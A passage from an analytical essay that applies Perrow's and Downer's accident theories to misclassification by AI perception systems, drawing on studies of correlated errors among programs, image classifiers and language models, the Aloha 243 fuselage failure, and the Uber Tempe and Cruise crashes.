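Of the 27 programs, six never failed and 23 were right in more than 99.9 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, when about 127 would be expected if they failed independently, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reworks the figures. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Programs from both universities shared faults, so having the same teacher can't fully explain them. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same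 as comparing the angles, which is not true at the limited precision the program used. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, and that people tend to get the same parts wrong.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. Five such systems, using 23 language models and three programming languages, wrote 69 programs, of which 48 passed the first test. In the million cases that followed, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 predicted. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

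Majority voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times in a million cases, while the average group of three failed 131 times. The worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419. So voting removed most of the errors that only one program made, but not those that two of the three shared.

The programmers worked from a shared specification, not a shared set of pictures, and their programs weren't trained to recognize objects. The experiments therefore show that separate development doesn't guarantee independent errors, but they don't show how strongly the errors of two image classifiers are correlated.

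### Image classifiers

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) measured how much the mistakes of 16 networks trained on ImageNet overlap. Its score, error consistency, is 0 if two classifiers err on the same pictures only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they err on exactly the same pictures. When both classifiers have the same error rate, the score equals r in the formula for the joint error rate.

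The researchers gave the networks and human volunteers line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. In all three tests, the networks agreed with one another in their errors more than people did. Networks can make similar mistakes even when their designs differ. The highest agreement score, 0.793, was between a 121-layer network and an 18-layer one of a different design. A network modeled on the brain's visual system scored 0.711 with a standard network.

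A follow-up, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), tested whether the training data was responsible. It compared a standard network, ResNet-50, with a network of another design trained on the same data, and with a second ResNet-50 trained on a version of ImageNet with altered textures. The error consistency was as follows:

| Test pictures | Same data, different design | Same design, different data |
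|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Altered textures | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Line drawings | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Silhouettes | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Conflicting shape and texture | 0.59 | 0.27 |

The average is 0.66 for networks that shared their data and 0.31 for networks that shared their design. The researchers attribute this to networks learning the same shortcuts from similar data. A network that could process only small pieces of a picture at a time, and so could not learn every shortcut, had less in common with ResNet-50 than a more flexible network did.

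This is the best direct evidence that training data can be a common cause of misperception, but part of the difference may come from accuracy. A network trained on altered textures should make fewer errors on such pictures, and two networks with unequal error rates can't reach a score of 1. The test pictures were also much harder than ordinary ones. The networks in the 2020 study labeled only 54 percent of the silhouettes correctly on average. A score of 0.66 on such hard pictures makes a correlation of 0.6 plausible for two classifiers that err 1 percent of the time, but doesn't directly show it.

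### Language models

Most of the work on shared errors from 2025 and 2026 concerns language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent for random choices among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

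Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that errors become more similar as models become more capable. If image classifiers follow the same pattern, the errors of the two best classifiers an army can buy may be less independent than those of two mediocre ones.

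When there are more than two classes, two classifiers can both be wrong and still disagree. If one labels the bus a launcher and the other labels it a tank, the weapon does not fire under the agreement rule. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure of common-mode failure that counts only identical wrong answers, as a share of all cases in which at least one model is wrong. In the example with two classes and error rates of 1 percent, this share is 0.5 percent if the errors are independent and 43 percent if their correlation is 0.6.

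Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

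Models also make similar errors outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three companies, on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Some of the apparent similarity may come from how researchers test the models. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended mainly on one small model. Little remained once Ali counted an answer as correct only if the model chose it in every ordering of the options. This does not refute Kim and colleagues, because Ali studied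 patterns across questions rather than identical wrong answers. But it is a reason not to treat every shared error as a sign of shared training data.

### One flaw in many copies

An army that buys one classifier will usually install it in many weapons. The copies are identical, so their errors on the same picture have a correlation of 1.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, made this point about weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. He measured the danger of such a weapon by the damage it could do before a person could correct it. If weapons of the same type share a flaw, many could fail at once and attack their own side, which he called "mass fratricide".

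The average number of errors may not reveal this danger. Suppose 100 weapons each encounter one bus a day, and each has a 1 percent chance of firing at it. If the errors are independent, the army should expect one error a day, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is less than one in a million. Suppose instead that the weapons make errors only on one day in a hundred, when a storm covers the streets with dirt and every weapon mistakes its bus for a launcher. The long-run average is still one error a day, but the errors happen 100 at a time.

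Two cars running the same software can make the same mistake within minutes of each other. According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), one of the company's driverless cars hit a pickup truck in Phoenix, Arizona, on December 11, 2023. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backward and at an angle, so that it stretched across a turn lane and a traffic lane. The tow truck did not stop, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers, nobody was hurt, and the damage was minor.

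Waymo found that its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move, because the pickup and the tow truck were pointing in different directions. This was an error in predicting motion, not a misperception, and Waymo did not say whether training data caused it. But the second car had the same software as the first, so it was no more likely to handle the situation correctly.

An advantage of identical copies is that one correction can repair them all. Waymo began installing new software nine days after the collisions and had updated the entire fleet by January 12. KRTV's *Waymo issues recall after two self-driving cars hit the same truck* reports that the recall covered up to 444 vehicles. An army could do the same if it noticed the flaw and could reach its weapons before they encountered many more buses.

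### Whether different sensors, data and methods restore independence

The evidence suggests that backups help more when the army chooses classifiers that differ in more important ways, but that the benefit depends on what differs.

Changing the training method may not be enough to make networks' mistakes differ. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) compared ordinary networks with networks trained mostly on unlabeled pictures. Networks of different kinds shared as many errors as networks of the same kind. A larger change in method had more effect. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) tested image generators, such as Imagen, converted into classifiers. On pictures with conflicting shape and texture, their errors were more like people's than like those of standard networks.

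Training on different data also helps, as the comparison of the two ResNet-50 networks indicates. But if two classifiers that each err 1 percent of the time had the same average score as those networks, 0.31, both would err on 0.32 percent of vehicles, about 32 times the rate for independent errors. The lowest score, 0.09, would still give about ten times that rate.

Using different kinds of sensors is the most promising option, because a radar doesn't register color and a heat camera doesn't need daylight. But *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* warns that developers can't assume independence even when networks use different sources of data. The paper adds that its results do not directly cover sensors as different as cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, so it is still uncertain how much independence such a combination provides. Physical differences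 also can't remove every shared cause of error. In the three-cue example, driving on dirt roads made a bus look like a launcher to both the ordinary camera and the heat camera.

A person can also provide a second opinion. Li and colleagues found an error consistency of only 0.15 to 0.45 between people and current vision models on their distorted pictures. This is lower than for most pairs of networks with the same training data, but the errors still aren't independent. If a person and a network each erred on 1 percent of vehicles, this consistency would mean that both erred on the same 0.16 to 0.46 percent.

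Engineers can test both classifiers together and count how often they err on the same vehicle, instead of guessing at the correlation. This is practical for moderate error rates. About 30,000 test vehicles without a joint error would show with 95 percent confidence that the joint rate is below 0.01 percent. Downer gives one failure in a billion hours as the standard for critical parts of airliners. To show with the same confidence that the joint rate is below that limit, engineers would need three billion hours of testing without a joint failure. For this reason, Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify an assumption of independence at such levels. Even a long joint test on asphalt also wouldn't measure how often both classifiers err on bare earth.

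### Whether a shared error is an interaction

When two classifiers mislabel the same bus because of similar training data, the cause lies outside both of them. Replacing either with a new network trained on the same pictures would probably not help, and an investigator who examined only one would not learn why the backup failed. This is a good reason not to treat the accident as the failure of a single module. The accident also involves two failures, so it meets the first requirement of Perrow's definition of a system accident.

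The second requirement is that the failures interact in an unanticipated way. Here the two errors don't interact, because neither classifier's label affects the other's, just as no engine on the 747 caused another to fail. The labels are combined only by the designers' own rule that the weapon may fire if both classifiers agree. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the closed valves, the open valve and the wrong indicator light had different causes, and together they produced a situation that the operators could not understand.

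A designer who assumes today that two networks trained on similar pictures err independently has made a known mistake, which points to a component failure in the design or the training data. Perrow did count common-mode connections as a source of complexity, and designers who multiplied 1 percent by 1 percent evidently did not expect a shared cause to make the classifiers err together, but the standard is what competent designers anticipate. Knight and Leveson published their warning in 1986, and evidence that image networks share errors has been available since at least 2020.

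The objection is stronger if the designers could not have known about the link. Two suppliers might have used the same foundation model without telling the army, or their separate picture collections might share a camera artifact that nobody can see. The link would then be as hidden as the one between the tanker's cargo and its engine room. But the tanker's leaking oil set off further events that the crew did not understand, whereas the two wrong labels have only the effect that the designers expected from two matching labels.

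## Do these errors belong to a third kind of accident?

Perrow believed that better engineering and management could prevent component failure accidents, and that only system accidents were unavoidable. The sociologist John Downer argues in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) that some accidents besides system accidents are also unavoidable. He calls an accident epistemic if it happens because a technical assumption proves false even though people had good reasons to hold it.

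The bus could be such a case. Nothing in the weapon broke, but the army assumed that the classifier would work as well in a new district as it had in tests. Whether that makes the accident epistemic depends on how good the army's reasons for that assumption were.

### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On April 28, 1988, a Boeing 737 was flying from Hilo to Honolulu when an 18-foot section of its upper fuselage tore off at 24,000 feet. The escaping air swept a flight attendant to her death, and eight other people suffered serious injuries. The pilots landed the plane on Maui.

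Boeing's designers had planned for a tear in the airplane's skin by dividing it into panels 10 inches square, bounded by strips called tear straps. They expected that a crack reaching a strap would change direction, so that the skin would flap open around a single panel and release the air safely. The design tolerated cracks of up to 40 inches, because the designers thought the worst damage would come from a broken engine blade. Boeing tested the design by driving two 15-inch blades through a pressurized section of fuselage, and the skin flapped open as planned.

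The trouble began where sheets of skin overlapped. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, early 737s had glue and three rows of rivets at these joints, and the glue was meant to carry the load. It had to stay very cold until shortly before use, and condensation or early hardening left some areas badly bonded. The accident then developed in five steps:

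1. Salt water crept into the badly bonded joint, corroded the aluminum and pushed the sheets further apart.
2. The rivets took over the load from the glue, and the sharp edges of the rivet holes concentrated the stress.
3. Small cracks formed at many neighboring holes.
4. Because the cracks lay in a row, they suddenly joined into one crack longer than 40 inches.
5. The tear straps could not contain a crack of that length, and the skin tore away.

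Engineers knew that metal fatigue, the weakening of metal under repeated stress, causes small cracks around rivets, but they believed that no such crack could grow from an undetectable size to 40 inches between two inspections. They had not recognized that a row of small cracks could join almost instantly.

Boeing had also tested the fuselage for fatigue by pressurizing and depressurizing a section 150,000 times, twice the number of cycles in the airplane's planned life, and found no major cracks. The Aloha airplane had been through only 89,680 cycles. But it was 19 years old, flew in warm, salty air and had badly bonded joints, while the test section was new, properly bonded and in a dry laboratory. Boeing later tested an old airframe, but that one was properly bonded and had not been flying in Hawaii.

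Under Perrow's scheme this is a component failure accident, because a single structure failed from a known cause. Downer accepts that classification but denies that the accident was therefore avoidable. His category supplements Perrow's two, because "component failure" describes how the failures were linked, while "epistemic" describes why people had trusted the component. Similarly, a carmaker can call a misperception a functional insufficiency without deciding whether anyone had good reasons to trust the function.

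### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

In *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, Downer (2019) bases his argument on what philosophers call the problem of relevance. An unlimited number of factors might affect a test, but testers can control only some of them, so they need a theory of which ones matter. If the theory is wrong, the same mistake can enter both the design and the test. Boeing's engineers thought fatigue depended mainly on the number of pressure cycles, so they repeated the cycles and left out the salt water.

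Downer gives another example, a bacterium that a German company modified in the late 1990s to turn plant waste into alcohol. According to him, the US Environmental Protection Agency's initial laboratory tests used sterile soil. When researchers in Oregon added the bacterium to living soil, it interacted with the soil's microorganisms, and the wheat growing there died within two weeks. The initial tests could not have revealed this danger because sterile soil has no living microorganisms.

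The history of the 737 makes Aloha a less convincing example. Reports of corrosion in the joints began in 1970, and Boeing dropped the glued design from production in 1972. From 1974, there were also reports that tear straps were coming unglued. By 1987, fatigue cracks had appeared at four joints on 737s in service, including the right-hand counterpart of the joint that later failed on the Aloha airplane. Boeing recommended inspecting all the joints, but the FAA required airlines to inspect only two, and the one that failed was not among them. A passenger noticed a crack in the fuselage while boarding but did not tell the crew.

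In *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, the US National Transportation Safety Board gives the probable cause as the failure of Aloha's maintenance program to detect the damage. It also criticizes the FAA's limited inspection order and the lack of a permanent repair. These findings don't settle whether the accident had epistemic causes, because investigators may not be looking for them. Kenny (2014), in *Blaming Deadmen*, applied Downer's category to a 2003 rail accident near Sydney and argued that public inquiries usually blame either a technical malfunction or an organization.

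Organizational sociologists would probably explain the Aloha accident as a normalization of deviance, Diane Vaughan's term for the gradual acceptance of warning signs. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes how this can happen when an organization treats the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. Downer objects that working machines are full of small irregularities and that only hindsight shows which of them were warnings. This is hard to accept for Aloha's maintenance, because inspectors found bulging skin, popped rivets or similar damage on almost every 737 in its fleet after the accident.

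Downer's argument is stronger for the engineers' belief in the tear straps. The FAA writes that several tests and the fleet's history seemed to confirm this belief, and that people knew about the corrosion and cracks but didn't fully understand their implications. But the reports of unglued straps were a reason for doubt.

Downer himself treats Aloha as an illustration. He argues that even the best-founded technical beliefs can be false, and that some accidents result from false beliefs, so epistemic accidents must exist. This argument is persuasive, but it does not show how common epistemic accidents are. He also admits that he has no simple rule for telling them from accidents that are somebody's fault, and that companies could use the category to deny responsibility.

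### The five contrasts

Downer compares epistemic accidents with Perrow's system accidents on five points. The last column of the table shows how each point applies to the bus on bare earth.

| | System accident | Epistemic accident | The mislabeled bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable? | No | No | The type of error is, the particular bus is not |
| More likely with | Complexity and tight coupling | Innovation | Innovation |
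| Likely to recur? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Challenges design theory? | Rarely | Yes | No |
| Value for learning | Little | High | High for this network, lower for others |

Engineers cannot foresee a system accident because small failures can combine in too many ways, or an epistemic accident because they trust a false belief. Neither reason applies well to the bus. In the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich says that learned systems will make mistakes such as failing to detect an obstacle, and that designers must provide for them. OODA Loop's *AI Accidents Framework from the Georgetown University CSET* summarizes a scheme in which one of three classes of AI accident covers malfunctions caused by abnormal or unexpected inputs.

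**Innovation.** A panel made of a new composite material is neither complex nor tightly coupled, but it is risky because engineers lack the decades of experience they have with aluminum. (Perrow, by contrast, thought exotic new materials had made aircraft safer.) A classifier is risky for the same reason. Airliner manufacturers change their designs slowly, so what they learn from one model still applies to the next. Developers often retrain networks, and even networks trained in the same way can behave differently on unfamiliar pictures, so a good record for one version is weaker evidence about the next. Downer (2024), in *Rational Accidents*, argues that the practices that make airliners reliable are hard to transfer to other technologies, such as nuclear reactors and deep-sea drilling platforms. They would also be hard to transfer to networks that change every few months.

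**Recurrence.** Suppose a system accident requires four independent failures, each present on one day in a hundred. All four will coincide on one day in 100 million, or about once in 270,000 years. A network that mislabels every bus on bare earth will mislabel the next one too. If 50 civilian vehicles pass each day and 20 percent are such buses, it will make ten errors a day.

Downer's example of recurrence is the de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner. One Comet crashed into the Mediterranean on January 10, 1954, and another on April 8, before investigators traced the cause to stress at the corners of the square windows. Networks can repeat a mistake much sooner, as when two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup within minutes.

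The misperception's tendency to recur is therefore good evidence that it is not a system accident, but it is not conclusive. Three Mile Island was a system accident, yet it came close to repeating a near miss at Davis-Besse 18 months earlier. The two plants had similar equipment, so their failures were not independent. Downer also reclassifies some counterexamples, such as a series of DC-10 cargo door accidents. Perrow counted them as system accidents, but Downer calls them component failures because they came from a single latch. The claim that system accidents don't recur is therefore partly true by definition. Recurrence also can't distinguish an epistemic accident from an ordinary component failure, since a badly designed valve will keep failing until somebody redesigns it.

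**Design theory.** Engineers already knew that valves sometimes stick, so Three Mile Island did not change their understanding of valves. Aloha made them revise their understanding of fatigue, tear straps and the life of a fuselage. The bus resembles the stuck valve in this respect, because its developers would discover that their pictures were one-sided but already knew that networks can learn to rely on backgrounds.

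**Learning.** After Aloha, the FAA required corrosion control programs and evidence from full-scale tests that widespread fatigue damage will not occur during an airplane's planned life. A mislabeled bus can be just as useful to that classifier's developers, who can add pictures of buses on bare earth and correct every copy. But a different network may have learned a different shortcut, so the same pictures may not help it.

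An organization also has to pay attention to what its machines encounter. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, cites Downer in a study of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. Uber's test drivers had regularly met people crossing like this and were trained to watch for them. Yet the car's software could not handle such pedestrians well, and Uber reportedly left some near misses unreviewed for several days.

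Macrae lists this among the "epistemic" sources of risk, but he uses the word more broadly than Downer, to include gaps in an organization's working knowledge as well as errors in basic theory. Under Downer's definition, the crash would be an epistemic accident only if Uber had good reasons to think its software could cope, and its own drivers' experience was evidence against that.

### The fatigue test and the benchmark

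Boeing's fatigue test resembles a benchmark on which a classifier does well before it fails in use.

| | Fatigue test | Classifier benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| What the testers measured | Cracking under repeated pressure | Accuracy on pictures from one collection |
| Result | No major cracks in 150,000 cycles | 99% of civilian vehicles labeled correctly |
| What they left out | Age, salt air and poor bonding | Buses on bare earth |

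Both results are correct for the conditions tested. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use "probative blindness" for safety work that gives people confidence the work does not justify. The term fits both tests, but Boeing had better reasons for its confidence than the army would have.

Boeing's engineers had decades of experience with aluminum airplanes and a theory of fatigue in which pressure cycles were the main cause. The theory was incomplete, but the FAA still regards cycles as the dominant factor in the fatigue of a pressurized fuselage. Developers have no comparable theory of which differences between pictures will matter to a network. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a good benchmark score is evidence of wider ability only if the model learned the concepts that the benchmark is about and did not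 train on the test data. Developers have known for years that models often fail to learn those concepts. Boeing also had a margin for error because it ran its test for twice the airplane's planned life. Doubling the number of test pictures gives no such margin if the new ones also show every bus on asphalt.

The missing conditions were also harder for Boeing to reproduce. Copying the Aloha airplane's history exactly would have meant exposing a badly bonded fuselage to salt air for 19 years, whereas an army can photograph buses on dirt roads in a few days. It is hard to call an assumption reasonable when people could have checked it so easily and had been warned that it might be false.

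This argument does not cover conditions that nobody thinks to check. A classifier might rely on invisible traces left by one type of camera, and an army that changed cameras might not know that this mattered. Researchers have described such traces, so developers can test for them, but there may be others that nobody has found.

### Known unknowns

If developers admit that they do not fully understand their networks, it is unclear which reasonable belief an accident could overturn. Perrow had already considered technologies that people use without understanding them. He distinguished transformation processes, such as chemical and nuclear reactions, from processes that assemble parts. With many transformation processes, he wrote in a passage reproduced in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999*, "we generally know what works, but sometimes do not know why". He thought small failures could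 spread through such systems in unexpected ways.

Training a network is similar. Developers know that it usually produces an accurate classifier, but often cannot say which cues the classifier uses. Perrow's theory might therefore already cover misperceptions without a third category.

Downer, however, calls transformation processes "known unknowns", because engineers know they don't understand them. His own category, epistemic accidents, is for "unknown unknowns", the mistakes in what engineers think they understand. On this view, an error by a poorly understood network would usually not be epistemic, since nobody was entitled to be confident about the network.

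But this reply could also undermine his main example. He reports that metal-fatigue engineers admit that even their best calculations for real aircraft are informed guesses. Fatigue had also already surprised the aviation industry when it destroyed the Comets in 1954. So fatigue in general was a known unknown too. If Aloha was an epistemic accident, it was because of the narrower belief that cracks could not reach 40 inches between inspections.

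Perrow's book contains a similar case from a transformation process. The start-up procedure at a chemical plant assumed that reducing the fuel gas pressure would directly affect a reactor's outlet temperature. This assumption failed at some pressures, because any fuel in excess of the air supply passed through unburned. Operators who watched only the temperature could therefore easily misjudge the pressure. An engineer at the plant wrote that the failure would not have occurred if they had known beforehand what they knew afterward. People can thus admit that they don't understand a process and still hold a specific false belief about it.

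The same is true of networks, so an investigator should identify the specific belief that people relied on, such as "this network will be as accurate on dirt roads as on asphalt," and ask whether it was reasonable at the time. A belief like "we understand this network" is too general to be useful.

### Familiar errors and overturned beliefs

The belief about dirt roads would not have been reasonable in 2026, because developers already knew about shortcuts and distribution shift. If the weapon hits the bus because its classifier relied on the background, the error is a familiar type, so the accident is not epistemic.

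Shaya's radar experiment provides a better candidate. Suppose an army wants its classifier to recognize 40 types of vehicle from a steep angle, but has images from that angle for only 30 of them. Its engineers add these images, which are clear and correctly labeled, to the training data. They expect accuracy to improve for the 30 types and, at worst, to stay the same for the other ten. In Shaya's test, accuracy for the other ten fell by more than half.

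If a weapon hit a bus of one of the ten neglected types because of this change, the accident would match Downer's description fairly well. The engineers had good reason for their belief, since more data usually helps. The error would recur until somebody noticed it, and developers would learn something from it about partly filled gaps in training data. The engineers could not easily have found it by testing, because they had no steep images of those ten types.

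The general warning about shortcuts gives engineers an obvious reason to test buses on dirt roads, but much less reason to suspect that good pictures of one vehicle will make the network worse at recognizing another. One could call this second problem a shortcut too, with the look of a steep image as the cue. But if types are defined that broadly, almost any misperception is of a known type, and Aloha would be just another case of metal fatigue.

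A reasonable belief can become unreasonable as knowledge improves. Downer suggests that the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident was partly epistemic, because the plant's flood defenses reflected the best knowledge of earthquakes when engineers designed them. He concedes that this claim is weaker if the operators should have updated the defenses as that knowledge improved. He also says that once an accident has exposed a false belief, another accident from the same cause is not epistemic. For networks, an experiment can expose a false belief without an accident. Shaya published the radar results in 2026, so engineers who ignored them in 2027 would have a much weaker excuse than engineers who made the same mistake in 2025.

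## When does a misclassification grow into a system accident?

Whether a misperception leads to a component failure accident or a system accident depends on what happens after it. Investigators have reconstructed three accidents in enough detail to compare them with Perrow's definitions. Two involved self-driving cars that used learned perception, and the third involved a missile battery that classified aircraft by rules people had written.

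### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo SUV that Uber had equipped with its own automated driving system, was traveling at about 44 miles per hour when Herzberg walked across the road ahead of it, pushing a bicycle. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance, and the driving system had reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

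The system used radar, cameras and lidar to detect objects, label them and predict where they would go. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away, but never labeled her a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
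| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The path the system predicted for an object depended on its label. The system generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and it could predict the same for a bicycle. An object labeled "other" had no assumed goal, so the system treated it as stationary. The system also used an object's past positions, but it discarded Herzberg's each time her label changed. Two or three seconds of those positions would have shown that she was crossing the road.

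Changing the label may therefore have done more harm than the wrong labels. A system that classified Herzberg as a bicycle throughout would have kept her earlier positions, although it might still have predicted that she would turn and follow the lane.

It is not entirely clear why the system never recognized a pedestrian. In one passage, the NTSB attributes this to a design that made no allowance for people crossing outside crosswalks. In another, it says that the system could identify pedestrians but did not expect them to cross there, and that identifying objects is hard for any such system. If the design explains the labels, they resulted partly from an engineer's decision; otherwise, they were misperceptions much like that of the bus.

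At 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane, and the system planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds before impact this was no longer possible, and the system registered an emergency. Uber's software then held back the brakes for one second so that the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the operator received no alert when the delay began. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme maneuvers. If the car could still avoid a collision after that second, it would brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually.

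The operator had been looking down toward where she kept her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the impact. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

A rough calculation shows that the delay was only part of the problem. When the system registered the emergency, the car was moving at 19.3 meters per second (43.2 miles per hour), and the recorded speeds put it about 22.3 meters from Herzberg. To stop from speed v within distance d, a car needs a steady deceleration of

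v² / 2d = 19.3² / (2 × 22.3) = 8.4 meters per second squared.

Uber limited automatic braking to 7 meters per second squared. The police estimated that the car could brake at about 9 on that road, so in theory it could have stopped just in time if the brakes had taken full effect at once. But Uber also limited how quickly the deceleration could build up, to 5 meters per second squared each second. The system therefore needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum, but it had only 1.2 seconds before impact. Even without the delay before braking, the car would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 miles per hour under these limits.

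The Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking might have saved Herzberg. It switched off whenever Uber's system was active, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from both. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of her movements, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. According to Macrae, the police calculated that Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to be clear of the car. That takes about half a second at a normal pace, so delaying the car by that long would have prevented the collision.

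### Who had anticipated the links

Several things failed in the Tempe accident, so it meets the first requirement for a system accident. Whether it meets the second depends on which interactions between those failures people had anticipated.

| Link | Who had anticipated it |
|---|---|
| The system fails to recognize something on the road | Uber, which was still developing the system and relied on an operator to correct it |
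| A person crosses outside a crosswalk | Uber's trainers, who prepared operators for it, although the software did not give pedestrians the goal of crossing there |
| A change of label erases the tracking history | Uber's designers knew the rule, but apparently nobody had worked out what it would do to a person whose label kept changing |
| The car delays braking in an emergency | Uber, which expected the operator to brake |
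| The factory braking is off | Uber and Volvo |
| The operator is not watching the road | Uber's managers, who had banned phones and caught 18 operators breaking the rule between April 2017 and February 2018 |

Uber gave nine of those 18 operators more training and fired the other nine. But it rarely checked recordings from the cameras facing the operators, and in the fall of 2017 it had gone from two operators per car to one. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It concluded that Uber "did not adequately manage the anticipated safety risk" of the system's limitations, including its inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path.

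The board was not applying Perrow's definitions, but its finding supports calling the crash a component failure. Uber put an operator in the car because it expected the software to make mistakes, so it had planned for a failure to brake, even if nobody had foreseen the exact reason. The operator then failed in a way that Uber had already seen in other operators. The situation was not hard to understand, either. The operator had a clear line of sight to Herzberg for the full 5.6 seconds, and the NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid or soften the collision.

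Macrae gives more weight to the structure of the system. He analyzed 48 public reports and documents about the crash, drawing on Perrow's ideas of complexity and coupling among others. He calls the path from unstable labels to missing predictions to late braking a "failure cascade". He calls the one-second delay a "disruption amplifier" because it allowed an ordinary event, a person crossing the road, to become critical. He also describes a form of coupling outside the car. Uber could put new software on public roads without first requiring it to pass a defined set of track tests, so a weakness in the code could quickly endanger people on the road.

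This is good evidence of tight coupling, but weaker evidence of interactive complexity. Most of the cascade ran in one direction through stages that the designers had put in order, as on an assembly line. The exception is the rule that erased an object's tracking history when its label changed. Relabeling an object left the system with less information about the object's movement, although a person's position doesn't depend on her label. An analyst who considers this the decisive link could reasonably call Tempe a system accident. Uber later changed the software to keep the history when a label changes.

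### The Cruise accident in San Francisco

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath.

In an analysis included in a regulatory filing by Cruise (2024), the engineering firm Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined Exponent's timeline with one from a law firm's investigation. He takes the absence of faults as a reason to look for functional insufficiencies.

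The car had tracked the woman correctly until the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before the car hit her too. It then lost track of her intermittently, detected only an occupied space ahead, and sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before hitting her. Exponent thought that a careful human driver would probably have hit her too. But it also calculated that the car could have avoided her by braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. Koopman stresses this finding because developers often cite fast reactions as an advantage of driverless cars.

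The dragging followed from a separate series of steps:

1. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent toward the next lane.
2. The software that detected collisions relied on this poor tracking and registered an impact on the side of the car instead of the front.
3. For a side impact, the car's response was to pull over in the outermost lane. For a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop.
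4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software did not accept the location as a stopping place.
5. The car came to a halt 1.78 seconds after the impact and began to move again at 1.83 seconds.
6. It reached 7.7 miles per hour before one wheel's rotation stopped matching the others', because of the woman's body, and this triggered another stop.

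Had the wheels not behaved abnormally, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

The software's label for the woman had no effect on the dragging. Exponent notes that after a collision the software treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as it would a pedestrian, so it would have responded the same way if it had labeled her correctly throughout. The harmful misperception was of her position. In Tempe, by contrast, the system located Herzberg fairly accurately at each moment but kept changing its label for her.

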